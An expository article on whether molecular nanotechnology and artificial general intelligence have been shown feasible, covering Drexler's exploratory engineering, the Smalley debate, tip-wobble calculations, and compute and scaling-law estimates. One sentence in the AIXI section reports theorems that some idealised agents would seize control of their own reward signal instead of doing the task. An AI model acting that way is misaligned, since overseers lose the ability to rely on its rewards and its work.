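# Have molecular nanotechnology and artificial general intelligence been demonstrated? The dispute and its standards of evidence

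## What is claimed, and four things "demonstrated" can mean

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed form of manufacturing in which machines not much larger than big molecules would build products a few atoms at a time by positioning reactive molecules. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Since the 1980s, advocates have said that science already shows both to be feasible. Critics have replied that hardly anyone outside a circle of enthusiasts believes this. They disagree about chemistry and computers, but also about the word "demonstrated", which people on both sides have used for at least four different claims.

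### Molecular nanotechnology

Covalent bonds, in which two atoms share a pair of electrons, are strong and point in definite directions. Diamond is stiff because each of its carbon atoms forms these bonds with four neighbours. In ordinary synthesis, a chemist mixes the ingredients without holding individual molecules in place, and heat knocks the molecules together in every position and orientation until enough of them meet in the right one. The chemist chooses molecules whose shapes and reactive groups favour the wanted product.

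Mechanosynthesis means making or breaking chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting parts, without relying on heat, light or current to drive the reaction. The idea goes back to *Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981), in which K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed molecular machinery that could position reactive groups with atomic precision. Chemists need complex strategies to alter one particular bond in a large molecule, but Drexler argued that a machine could select the bond by its position alone.

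A molecular assembler would do this work. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) compares it to an industrial robot that holds reactive molecules and so controls when and where they react. In *Critique of Nanotechnology*, part of a debate with Drexler printed in the *Whole Earth Review* in 1990, the science journalist Simson Garfinkel described an assembler as a device a few hundred atoms across that would carry a computer and a robotic arm and build copies of itself. Drexler's reply corrected a common misreading, for which he took some of the blame, that assemblers would usually handle lone atoms. They would usually position small reactive groups to within a tenth of a nanometre (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre, about four zinc atoms side by side), and each reaction would add one or several atoms to the workpiece.

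Self-copying became part of the proposal because a single machine would build too slowly. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. At one atom per microsecond, which Drexler gave in 1981 as the speed of a fast enzyme, one machine would need more than a trillion years to build it. Finishing in an hour would take over 10¹⁶ machines working at once. Nobody could make that many one by one, but if one machine and all its copies kept copying themselves, there would be enough after 54 doublings.

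Later designs mostly replaced the free-roaming robot with the nanofactory, a desktop system in which many molecular machines fixed in place pass parts to one another. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, a sceptical 2023 essay, describes the idea as factory mass production shrunk to the nanoscale, with tiny belts, gears and manipulators. The usual building material is diamondoid, a family of stiff, diamond-like covalent solids.

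Most people who work in nanotechnology do none of this. Their field covers fine particles, coatings, and chips with very small features, and its products are on sale. Garfinkel found three meanings of "nanotechnology" in use by 1990. The director of a nanofabrication facility at Cornell University meant chip-making techniques carried to smaller dimensions, an MIT chemist meant synthetic organic chemistry, and Drexler meant self-copying machines. Confusion over the word has had violent consequences. IEEE Spectrum's *Nanotech Terrorists Apparently Don't Know What Nanotechnology Is* reported that a group that feared runaway self-copying nanoparticles had claimed at least two bomb attacks on researchers in Mexico. The same confusion undermines many arguments about feasibility, since a successful sunscreen or transistor is not evidence that an assembler is feasible.

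### Artificial general intelligence

The one-sentence definition of AGI doesn't specify which people a system must match, on how many tasks, or how closely. Researchers dispute the threshold, and attempts to turn it into a test have not ended the disagreement. The earliest known use of the term is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which defines AGI as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. A program that passed every university examination but could not run a warehouse would not meet this definition.

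Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who did most to spread the term "AGI", has doubts about every word in it. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he concedes that no real system is general without limit, although some are more general than others. He also points to a paper that collected more than seventy definitions of "intelligence". Two people can therefore agree on everything that a system does and still disagree about whether it is an AGI. They could disagree in this way about a nanofactory only in borderline cases.

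### Four claims

When somebody says that one of these technologies "has been demonstrated", the statement may mean any of the following:

1. Possibility: the laws of physics allow such a thing to exist.
2. Route: somebody knows a sequence of steps that leads from present tools to the thing.
3. Construction: somebody has built it.
4. Performance: it does what its advocates said it would do, at the speed and cost they gave.

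Drexler's statements about his designs were mostly about possibility. In the 1990 debate he distinguished them from predictions and said that they were meant only to show what is "physically possible". He described devices that no one would try to build at the time, because the tools did not exist, and that no one was likely to build later, because better designs would exist by then. *Looking Forward*, by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to promote molecular nanotechnology, makes the same distinction. It says that people could have conceived and analysed the technology, "though not built" it, using science that was forty years old at the time of writing.

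A dispute over possibility can be as narrow as whether one kind of ring of atoms is stable. Parts of Drexler's proposed mechanical computer contained four-membered rings. Garfinkel objected that such rings are inherently unstable and would begin to disintegrate at 25 kelvin, far below room temperature. Drexler answered that at that temperature the rings react with one another rather than fall apart, and that the structure of the machine would keep them from meeting. He added that Rick Danheiser, the MIT chemist who had first criticised the rings, agreed with him. If Drexler was right, his answer removes one objection to one component, but it doesn't bring anyone closer to knowing how to make that component or the rest of the computer.

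The 1981 paper does lay out a route. Engineers would learn to design proteins that fold into predictable shapes and use them to build molecular machines. Those machines would then build a second generation from compact covalent structures that could work without water and at extreme temperatures. At the time, chemists could not predict how natural proteins fold. Drexler thought that this mattered less than it seemed, because an engineer can choose which proteins to use. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has some 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences. If only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, 10⁶⁰⁰ usable sequences would remain.

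He has turned out to be right about that first step. Protein design is now an established field, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. This successful forecast deserves some weight as evidence about the start of the route, but it does not show that a protein machine can build a diamondoid one, which the nanofactory depends on. Arguments about AGI have a similar gap. The steady improvement of AI systems is evidence that present methods can make progress, but it does not show that they can reach AGI. A person may be sure that thinking machines are possible and still doubt that anyone has found a way to build them.

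For a nanofactory, construction is the easiest claim to check. Gubrud took assemblers seriously enough to write about the wars they might cause, and he thought they might arrive within a few decades. He also wrote that in the race to develop them "no one is even close". These views are consistent, because he thought assemblers were possible but did not claim that anyone had built one. Likewise, a laboratory that forms one chosen bond by mechanical positioning has carried out mechanosynthesis, but it has not built a nanofactory.

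Inspecting a machine cannot settle whether AGI has been built. Computers that run AI programs look alike whether or not the program is general, so an observer can judge only by what the system does, and the verdict then depends on the disputed threshold. For AGI, construction and performance are therefore nearly the same test, unless performance includes what advocates have promised beyond matching human ability. A system might equal people at most intellectual tasks and yet cost more than they do, or work too slowly to change any industry.

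The promises for molecular manufacturing also go well beyond the claim that it can exist. Gubrud reported a typical estimate that assemblers could copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes. At that rate, the 54 doublings worked out above would take thirteen and a half hours. The Foresight Institute has estimated that products would cost tens of cents per kilogram to make, excluding design, intellectual property and regulation. A machine that took a year to produce a visible speck of diamond would be a historic achievement in chemistry, but it would still refute both figures.

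A working nanofactory would prove that nanofactories are possible and show at least one way to build them. A proof that they are possible would not by itself provide a method or a machine. Failure to build one is harder to interpret. Garfinkel granted that nobody can prove that something cannot exist, since the designer can always propose another arrangement of atoms. Decades without a nanofactory are therefore weak evidence that the laws of physics rule one out, especially if few laboratories have tried, but they do count against claims that one could be built quickly.

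### How the two claims came to be paired

AI researchers were making large promises before the word "nanotechnology" existed. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. This was a claim about what is possible. By 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon was predicting that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, a claim about what would be built and by when. The twenty years passed without such machines, and later advocates of AGI faced the doubts that this and similar forecasts had created.

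Drexler took his argument to a general audience in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which popularised the assembler and included a chapter on thinking machines. He made the technical case in *Nanosystems* (1992), a revision of the doctoral thesis he wrote at MIT under Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. The Association of American Publishers named it the best computer science book of the year. That category fits a complaint Garfinkel had already made, that the loudest spokesmen for nanotechnology were computer scientists rather than the chemists and materials scientists who had experience of moving atoms about. He wrote of a "cult". Drexler's explanation was that chemists study what exists today, while computer scientists think as engineers do and are used to technological revolutions. Both observations may be true, and together they explain why outsiders kept asking who else believed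 the argument, but they don't bear on whether the chemistry works.

The two technologies were also linked for practical reasons. Molecular machinery was expected to make enormously powerful computers possible, with at least 10¹⁵ active elements per cubic centimetre by Drexler's estimate. Machine intelligence might in turn help with design, which the Foresight Institute expected to be perhaps the largest cost of a nanofactory's products. The institute says it has been interested in machine intelligence since its founding for that reason. Gubrud's paper, which contains the first known use of "artificial general intelligence", was written for a nanotechnology conference. Goertzel did not know of it when, in about 2002, he asked friends for a book title to replace "Real AI" and the researcher Shane Legg suggested the same term.

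By then the pairing had reached a wide public. In the *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) named robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together as threats to the human species. The Foresight Institute's news forum carried announcements from the Singularity Institute, a small organisation devoted to advanced AI, among items on smart dust and quantum computing. Chemists meanwhile argued about nanotechnology as a separate question from AI. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presented the arguments of Drexler and Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who denied that assemblers could work.

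On forums about the dangers of AI, molecular nanotechnology became a stock example of what a superhuman machine might invent. *For FAI* (short for "friendly AI"), a LessWrong post by a contributor with some background in materials science, objected to this. The contributor thought smarter-than-human AI was more likely than molecular nanotechnology, and held that tying the two together made the case for AI safety less credible to physicists. The argument is sound, because two uncertain things together are less probable than either alone, and a reader who rejects the chemistry may reject the computer science too. It is just as easy to make the converse mistake and accept the chemistry because of the computer science, but progress in AI since then is no evidence about mechanosynthesis.

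The dispute has produced three views of what would justify belief. Drexler and his supporters hold that calculation from known physics, with wide safety margins, can establish that a machine is feasible before anyone has the tools to build it. Their critics hold that only a working experiment can do so, and IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology?* called for experiments to replace the calculations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, argued in his 2007 essay *Is Molecular Nanotechnology "Scientific"?* that a belief can be reasonable to hold, or "merely rational", even if it falls short of the standard for scientific knowledge.

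## The view that calculation from known physics can establish feasibility

Engineers often calculate whether a bridge will stand before anyone builds it, using the known strength of steel and the expected weight of traffic. Drexler extends this practice in his case for molecular nanotechnology, applying it to machines that nobody yet has the tools to make. He calls this approach exploratory engineering or, in *Nanosystems*, theoretical applied science.

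### Exploratory engineering

Most engineering projects begin with a conceptual design, a rough scheme that shows whether the thing could work. Drexler, quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), says that exploratory engineering resembles this phase but serves a different purpose. LessWrong's short wiki entry *Exploratory engineering* explains that an exploratory design leads only to an understanding of what some future factory could produce, rather than to a product as an ordinary design does. Drexler's favourite example is spaceflight, which engineers judged possible before anyone could build the rockets.

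The designer may use only accepted physics. Appendix A of *Nanosystems* sets out the rules, and *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*, by Chris Phoenix, quotes the central ones. Phoenix was director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that studied molecular manufacturing and took its feasibility seriously. Drexler rejects any device that would violate the second law of thermodynamics or need a material stronger than those already known or described by accepted physical models. If a design needs a stronger material than these, the designer must change it rather than assume that someone will discover one.

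The exploratory engineer picks a remaining design that is easy to analyse, even if it is far from the best. Diamondoid is a suitable material because stiff covalent solids in a vacuum behave more predictably than floppy molecules in water. The mechanical computer in *Nanosystems* uses sliding rods for a similar reason, since Drexler could calculate the motion of a rod with more confidence than the behaviour of electrons in a very small circuit.

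The designer then adds large margins to cover errors in the calculation. An error of a third in an estimated force is a serious problem for a physicist testing a theory, but a bearing that can take three times the expected load will still turn. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle add that a designer should state every assumption and trade-off, and should look for broad regions of workable designs so that the scheme does not depend on one exact arrangement of parts.

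An engineer who reasons this way can claim only a lower bound on what future technology could do. If a clumsy computer made of rods could reach a certain speed, future engineers could build one at least that fast, presumably with a better design.

Drexler sometimes makes a stronger claim. *Nanosystems* opens with a list of capabilities, which Rintamaki (2024) reproduces in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*. They include more than a million mechanosynthetic operations per second in each device, and the assembly of a kilogram of product in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours). Drexler wrote that these capabilities appear "both physically possible and practically realizable". Physics can support the claim that they are possible, but "practically realizable" also implies that people could find a way to achieve them.

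### Science, engineering and the burden of proof

Drexler thinks much of the hostility to his work comes from confusing science with engineering. Farnam Street's *The Difference Between Science And Engineering* prints his explanation, from the 2013 book *Radical Abundance*. Scientists start from the physical world and work towards general theories, whereas engineers start from a plan and work towards a physical object. At most one of several competing theories is right, but an engineer can use any design that works. One failed prediction can disprove a theory that has passed every earlier test, while one successful design can validate a concept after many failed versions. A scientist may see endless unknowns in an engineering problem and conclude that nobody knows enough to solve it, where an engineer may find a way round most of them.

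Phoenix concludes from this that scientists can check an exploratory design for specific errors, but under the rules of science they cannot accept it before anyone has tested it. If they find no error, he thinks they should say "I don't know" and wait for the engineers. He calls a scientist who declares molecular manufacturing unworkable without naming an error "unscientific". Freitas and Merkle add in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that one feasible design is enough to establish feasibility, whereas no critic can rule out every design, as Garfinkel had already conceded.

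The logic is correct, but it helps the advocates less than it seems to. To show that a design is feasible, its author must show that every essential part would work, because one bad part is enough to make the machine fail. Appendix A's stricter rule therefore rejects any proposal that is "inadequately substantiated". That rule puts the burden of proof on the designer, but Phoenix shifts it to the critic. If a chemist objects that nobody has shown that a certain tool would transfer its atom, she has not found an error, but by Drexler's own rule she has given a good reason to set the design aside until somebody shows that it would.

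For the same reason, it means little that critics have published few detailed refutations. The Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* claims that nobody has suggested any flaws in the analysis in *Nanosystems*. This would be impressive if many qualified people had checked the book for them. Rintamaki, who is sympathetic enough to plan his own experiments, found surprisingly little recent technical writing on whether the technology is feasible, and thought most of it poor. He concluded that the mathematics works well enough "to be interesting", but suspected that the real machines would be slower and weaker than the book suggests.

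### How far a molecular tip wobbles

*Nanosystems* addresses thermal noise with a calculation that shows the method at its best. An assembler must hold a reactive molecule over the right atom, but at room temperature heat makes the tip of its tool shake. If the tip strays too far, the molecule may react with a neighbouring atom instead. Some early critics argued that this thermal noise would make molecular machines in general impossible.

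Treat the tip as a weight on a spring. The stiffness of the spring, *k*ₛ, is the force needed to push the tip aside by a given distance, in newtons per metre (N/m). Moving the tip a distance *x* stores an energy of ½*k*ₛ*x*². Statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that deals with heat and large numbers of particles, fixes the average of this energy at ½*kT*, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Setting the two equal gives the typical size of the wobble, σ:

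σ = √(*kT* / *k*ₛ)

*Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999) gives 10 N/m as a typical stiffness for nanometre-sized diamondoid components. At 300 kelvin, about the temperature of a warm room, the thermal energy *kT* is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the root-mean-square thermal displacement σ is about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are more than seven times as far apart.

Suppose an error occurs when the tip is at least 0.1 nanometres out of place. The displacements follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ, so the chance of an error depends only on 0.1 nanometres divided by σ.

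| Stiffness | Wobble (σ) | 0.1 nm as a multiple of σ | Chance of being at least 0.1 nm off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 N/m | 0.029 nm | 3.5 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 10 N/m | 0.020 nm | 4.9 | about 1 in a million |
| 20 N/m | 0.014 nm | 6.9 | about 4 in a trillion |

A cube of diamond 100 nanometres on a side contains about 176 million atoms. A machine with a stiffness of 10 N/m, placing them one at a time, would misplace about 160. At 20 N/m, it would misplace an atom in only about one cube in 1,500. Doubling the stiffness cuts the error rate by a factor of more than 200,000, which is why Drexler emphasizes stiff materials. Cooling also helps. Freitas puts the thermal wobble at about 0.01 nanometres at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

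The same sensitivity can hurt the designer. Placement errors depend on the stiffness of the whole mechanical loop, from the tip through the arm and frame and back to the workpiece, and a chain of springs is softer than any spring in it. A 10 N/m tip on a 10 N/m arm has a combined stiffness of 5 N/m, at which about 90,000 atoms in the cube would be misplaced.

The model makes three simplifications. First, it is harmonic: the restoring force grows in proportion to the displacement, whereas a real structure may soften when pushed far enough. Second, it is classical, so it ignores quantum uncertainty. This matters little here because thermal vibration is "overwhelmingly more important" for nanomechanical parts at room temperature, according to the reference work AccessScience. Third, it is one-dimensional, whereas a real tip can stray sideways in two directions. With equal stiffness in both,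 the chance of being at least a distance *x* off target is exp(−*x*²/2σ²). For a 0.1-nanometre error, this gives about six in a million at 10 N/m and three in a hundred billion at 20 N/m. Both probabilities are higher than those in the table, but a moderate increase in stiffness would offset the difference.

A more serious problem is that the calculation leaves out chemistry. It gives only the share of time that the tip spends too far from its target. A perfectly placed tip might still pull off the wrong atom, stick to the surface, or rearrange itself into something useless, and Smalley's objections to assemblers were of this chemical kind. The calculation also does not show how to make the tip. It is a good answer to critics who thought that heat alone ruled out precise molecular machinery, but it does not address the other objections.

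### What simulation can add

Designers use computer simulation for the chemistry. Chemists describe a group of atoms by its potential energy surface, which gives the energy of every possible arrangement of the atoms. On this surface, a stable structure lies at the bottom of a valley, and the height of the lowest pass out determines how long the structure will last at a given temperature.

Researchers explore this landscape computationally in two main ways. Molecular mechanics treats atoms as balls joined by springs. It requires little enough computing time to simulate a turning gear of many thousands of atoms, but in its usual form it cannot represent a bond breaking. Quantum-chemical methods calculate how the electrons behave, so they can follow a reaction from start to finish. They require far more computing time, and researchers usually apply them to a small piece of the machine. They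 also rely on approximations, which chemists have tested against experiments, but mostly for molecules much more ordinary than the tip of an assembler's arm.

With these methods a designer can check that a bearing holds together, calculate its stiffness, and put the result into the formula for the wobble. A designer can also study the reactions. In 2008 Freitas and Merkle published *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis*, a theoretical study of nine tool tips for building diamond, in which they calculated both the intended reactions and unwanted side reactions. The study supplies much of the chemistry that the wobble formula lacks, but in 2024 Rintamaki knew of no published experiment that had followed it up directly.

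An accurate simulation of a finished part may not show how to make it, because the simulation usually starts with every atom already in place. A part that is stable when finished can be unstable when half-built. Carbon atoms at the edge of an unfinished diamondoid part, for example, lack some of their neighbours and tend to bond with one another or with any stray molecule nearby. A synthesis must take the part through all of its unfinished states, and at each step the intended reaction must outcompete every other possible reaction. The arm that Drexler designed in *Nanosystems* has about four million atoms, so proving that the finished arm is stable would still leave a very long list of steps to work out, even if many of them repeat.

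Drexler and his supporters acknowledge this gap. Worth's 1999 review of *Nanosystems* on the website Slashdot quotes the book's admission that the ability to model molecular machines "has far outrun our ability to make them". *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, written by advocates, credits Drexler with the basic scientific case for feasibility but says that "a great many technical challenges" remain before anyone can demonstrate it. These advocates seem to regard the case and the demonstration as separate achievements, which is more careful than much of what both sides have written.

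### The reply that a route can come in stages

Advocates answer that nobody needs to build the four-million-atom arm with present tools, because early machines could be crude as long as they could build better ones. Drexler proposed starting from designed proteins in 1981. Drexler (2015), in *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks*, a talk for a United States Department of Energy workshop, described a possible early machine, a device like a 3D printer, 50 to 100 nanometres across, that would operate in liquid.

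The design fits the heading of one of Drexler's slides, "Solving problems by avoiding them". The machine's frame and moving parts would be proteins or pieces of DNA that assemble themselves. The machine would move a catalytic tool over the workpiece to activate chosen sites, and the operators would then wash in building blocks that bind only to those sites, so the machine would not have to carry them. Repeating the cycle with other kinds of block would build up the product layer by layer. Light of three colours would drive the motors by changing the shape of dye-like molecules. Each motor would use hundreds of these molecules, because each would push only weakly and some would fail.

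He used the same formula for the wobble, but with easier numbers. The blocks would be about a nanometre across, so the tool would have to stray a full nanometre to make a mistake. Drexler wanted each intended reaction to fail, and each unintended one to happen, less than once in a million times. By his estimate, the tool would then have to be at least 10¹² times as concentrated at the right site as at the neighbouring one. If σ is an eighth of a nanometre, the chance of straying a full nanometre is below one in 10¹⁴, about a hundred times lower than necessary. This requires a stiffness of only about 0.25 N/m, whereas the same ratio at a distance of 0.1 nanometres would require roughly 26 N/m, about a hundred times as much. A soft protein machine could therefore place large blocks reliably even though it could never place single atoms.

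Drexler's proposal improves on an argument from possibility alone because it begins with molecules that chemists can already make. He expected the first, coarse machines to build better ones, with smaller blocks, denser bonding and stiffer materials, but his talk gives no calculation for those later steps comparable to the one for the first machine. Even for the first machine, some of his figures carry question marks, including the estimate that it would make its own weight in product every day. The route from protein machines to diamondoid ones is therefore not established. Rintamaki prefers to begin instead with microscope tips that move atoms on cold surfaces in a vacuum. He lists five milestones: mechanosynthesis of any kind, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler and an object large enough to see. In 2024 he regarded the first as well established and wrote that no one had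 yet made a motor by mechanosynthesis.

Freitas and Merkle point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that if one approach fails, another may succeed. This is a sensible attitude in a design office, but as an argument it has a weakness, because an advocate can give the same answer however many approaches fail. Exploratory engineering also gives no dates, so in 2004 Freitas and Merkle used history to estimate one. Forty-five years had passed between the first hand-operated self-copying device of ordinary size and the first automatic one. They added the same interval to the early 1970s, when biologists had put together living amoebae from the parts of others, and suggested that the first assembler or nanofactory might arrive between 2015 and 2019, but none did.

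### Whether the method works for artificial general intelligence

Drexler could calculate the wobble of a tip because physicists had long understood how springs and heat behave. The computer scientist Nick Szabo, who warmly recommends the method in *Theoretical Applied Science*, attributes its reliability to the maturity of the physics and chemistry behind it. No theory of intelligence is as mature. Nobody has a formula that predicts from a computer's speed and memory whether it could match people at most intellectual tasks. AI researchers do not even agree on what counts as progress. Meaningness' *How should we evaluate progress in AI?* names six fields whose standards they have borrowed, including engineering, philosophy and "spectacle", and argues that these standards lead research in different directions.

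Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, nevertheless try to apply the method to artificial intelligence. They start from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable way the world might be, giving more weight to simpler ones. It adjusts the weights as observations come in, then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer could run it. Muehlhauser and Hibbard therefore exclude AIXI itself and work with finite versions, one of which has played Pac-Man. Researchers have proved theorems about such agents, for example that some kinds would seize control of their own reward signal instead of doing the task the reward was meant to encourage.

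These theorems describe what a certain kind of agent would do if somebody built it. They do not establish how much computing power a useful version would need, which an argument for feasibility must do. A design in *Nanosystems* includes an atom count, a stiffness and an error rate, whereas AIXI amounts to an instruction to consider everything. Muehlhauser and Hibbard acknowledge that they are stretching Drexler's definition, and they report that some experts doubt whether approximations of AIXI lead towards human-level AI.

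Other researchers have used the brain to estimate how much computing power artificial general intelligence would need. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much would match the brain. One of his methods is simple multiplication. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second on average. If a computer needs between one and a hundred operations to imitate each signal, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, given the right software.

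This estimate resembles Drexler's calculations in that it multiplies physical quantities and allows for error. But its condition, "given the right software", assumes nearly everything in dispute. Calculating the power supply for an assembler would similarly leave the assembler itself to be designed. A single high-end AI processor can now perform roughly 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, but that speed alone does not make it an AGI. The estimate does help against the objection that no affordable computer could ever be powerful enough, much as the wobble formula helps against the objection about heat.

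Scaling laws come from measurements of AI systems. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many language models of different sizes and measured their error in predicting the next piece of a text. The error fell along a smooth curve as model size, training data and computing power increased, and some trends held over more than seven powers of ten. With the best use of resources, ten times the computing power cut the error by about 11 per cent.

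The curve is better evidence than anything in *Nanosystems* in one respect, because every point on it is a system that somebody built and tested. A laboratory can also check the curve's predictions by training a larger model. But the researchers fitted the curve to their results rather than deriving it from an established theory, so they had no independent reason to expect it to continue far beyond the range they had measured. The curve also predicts only the error in guessing text, and nobody knows what value of that error, if any, would correspond to matching people at most intellectual tasks.

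## The view that only a working experiment establishes feasibility

Predictions calculated for molecules sometimes fail in the laboratory, and many chemists and physicists give them little weight until somebody has tried the reaction. Drexler's best-known critics shared this attitude but drew different conclusions from it. Smalley said assemblers could never work. Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, thought the machines in *Nanosystems* broke no obvious law of physics but would be far harder to make than their supporters believed. Philip Moriarty, a University of Nottingham physicist who moves single molecules with microscope probes, wanted to see one basic reaction performed.

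### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley set out his objections in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in September 2001. According to its subtitle, nanometre-scale robots would never arrive. Smalley imagined an assembler that picks up atoms one at a time. He noted that in an ordinary reaction, five to fifteen atoms move at the same time within a space about a nanometre across. To control the result fully, the assembler would need a finger for each atom. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they could not be much thinner than the atoms they held, and they would not all fit. Smalley called this the fat fingers problem.

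The sticky fingers problem is that a finger may be unable to release the atom it carries. A finger can hold a reactive atom only by attracting it or bonding to it, and the atom will transfer to the workpiece only if it binds more strongly there than to the finger. If the grip is too weak, however, the finger may lose the atom on the way. Smalley concluded that putting every atom in its place would take "magic fingers", a phrase that the Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* quotes to dispute it.

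Drexler and seven colleagues published a reply that year, and in April 2003 he wrote an open letter to Smalley. Drexler wrote that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes (the structures in cells that build proteins), "neither have nor need" such fingers. An assembler would position a whole reactive molecule, and the bonds within the molecule would hold its atoms in place.

This answers the fat fingers problem as Smalley had stated it, since chemists routinely make one end of a molecule react without holding the other. The sticky fingers problem is harder to dismiss, because a tool must still release whatever it delivers. The best answer came from quantum-chemical calculations that Stephen Walch and Ralph Merkle had published in 1998. Their tool holds a carbon atom by a double bond, made up of a strong bond along the line between the two atoms and a weaker one (a pi bond) beside it. The tool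 pushes the carbon atom into a pair of atoms on a diamond surface, which bond to it. Turning the tool by 90 degrees breaks the pi bond, and pulling the tool away breaks the other, leaving the carbon atom on the diamond. If the calculations were right, they solved the sticky fingers problem for one reaction.

### Enzymes, water and machine-guided chemistry

In December 2003 Baum printed the open letter in *Chemical & Engineering News* with three further letters. Smalley began his reply by welcoming Drexler's agreement that the fingers were impossible. He argued that the fingers would be no better at placing molecules than at placing atoms, since a molecule has more atoms to control. On the comparison with enzymes, he granted that a machine using something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he asked where it would get its enzymes, how it would select the right one, and how it would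 detect when one was damaged.

He also pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes work in water. Water helps give a protein its shape, because the protein's oily parts turn away from it while other parts are drawn towards it. Smalley inferred that such tools could never build anything unstable in water, and he noted that living things make no steel, copper or silicon crystals. Chemists had failed for centuries to find a chemistry that was as selective as an enzyme's and worked in a dry vacuum, so Smalley wanted Drexler to describe any such chemistry he had in mind.

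Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the reactants together instead of random motion in a solvent. Keeping molecules apart until they reached the intended site would prevent most side reactions. At the site, the machine would hold them at the best angle while they vibrated against each other more than a trillion times a second. Drexler expected well-chosen reactants to allow about a million operations per second, as reliable as the switching in a computer. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would have to change the conditions or make something else.

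In his last letter, Smalley disputed that final point. He said he had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. He argued that a robot arm pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. The atoms can move in many independent ways and must follow a particular path to produce the right reaction, but an arm can move in only a few. Smalley thought only something like an enzyme could guide the atoms along that path, and he again said this would require a liquid. He ended the letter by telling Drexler that Drexler and the people around him had "scared our children".

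Jones did not believe that assemblers were practical, but he thought Smalley's argument against them was wrong. In a post on his blog, Soft Machines, collected under *If biology is so smart, how come it never invented the mobile*, he pointed out that chemistry works in an ordinary flask even though nothing guides the molecules. On the potential energy surface, the starting materials and the product usually lie in two valleys joined by a pass, and the molecules take the pass because every other route requires too much energy. Fixing one reactant to a surface simplifies this landscape by removing some of the possible movements. Smalley's argument, if sound, would rule out conventional chemistry as well. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* reports that Moriarty also thought Smalley had misunderstood mechanosynthesis. Smalley's case that assemblers were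 impossible had little support left after these two determined critics of assemblers rejected it.

Smalley was also wrong to claim that enzymes work only in water. The Foresight Institute replied that Aleksey Zaks and Alexander Klibanov had shown in 1984 that many enzymes also work in organic solvents, and that some act on vapours with no liquid present. This evidence helps Drexler less, because cells made those enzymes in water and none of them builds diamond.

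Neither side answered the other's best question. Merkle complained that Smalley never dealt with the published calculations of particular reactions, and Smalley did not estimate how short his short list was. Drexler cited *Nanosystems* and Merkle's computations but named no reaction of the required kind that anyone had performed. Smalley treated the lack of a working strategy as a silent admission that the idea could not work. That does not follow, because an unfinished plan may still be a good one, although it gives an outsider little reason for confidence.

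### Heat, surfaces and friction

In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, another Soft Machines post, Jones called *Nanosystems* a carefully written book without obvious errors. But he thought that nanoscale science had overtaken some of its estimates, and that many vital parts were still "black boxes", meaning that Drexler had specified what they should do but not how they would do it. Scott, Jones and Moriarty (2005) give the transcript, published in *Nanotechnology*, of a debate at Nottingham in which Jones put his physical objections to two advocates, J. Storrs Hall and David Forrest.

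He began with thermal motion. A small object in water obeys an equation named after the physicist Paul Langevin:

*m* d*v*/d*t* = *F* − *γv* + *R*(*t*)

Here *m* is the object's mass, *v* its velocity and *F* the driving force, while *γv* is the drag of the water and *R*(*t*) is the force of random collisions with water molecules. Mass matters a great deal for a submarine, and the random force is negligible, but a nanometre-scale machine has so little mass that drag and collisions dominate. If the motor stops on a diamond ball 100 nanometres across that is moving through water at a millimetre per second, the ball will coast for about two thousandths of a nanometre, much less than the width of an atom. Collisions jostle it at typical speeds nearly fifty times its original speed. Jones concluded that scaled-down gears and pumps are poorly suited to these conditions, and that cells do well in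 them because their soft machines use the random motion.

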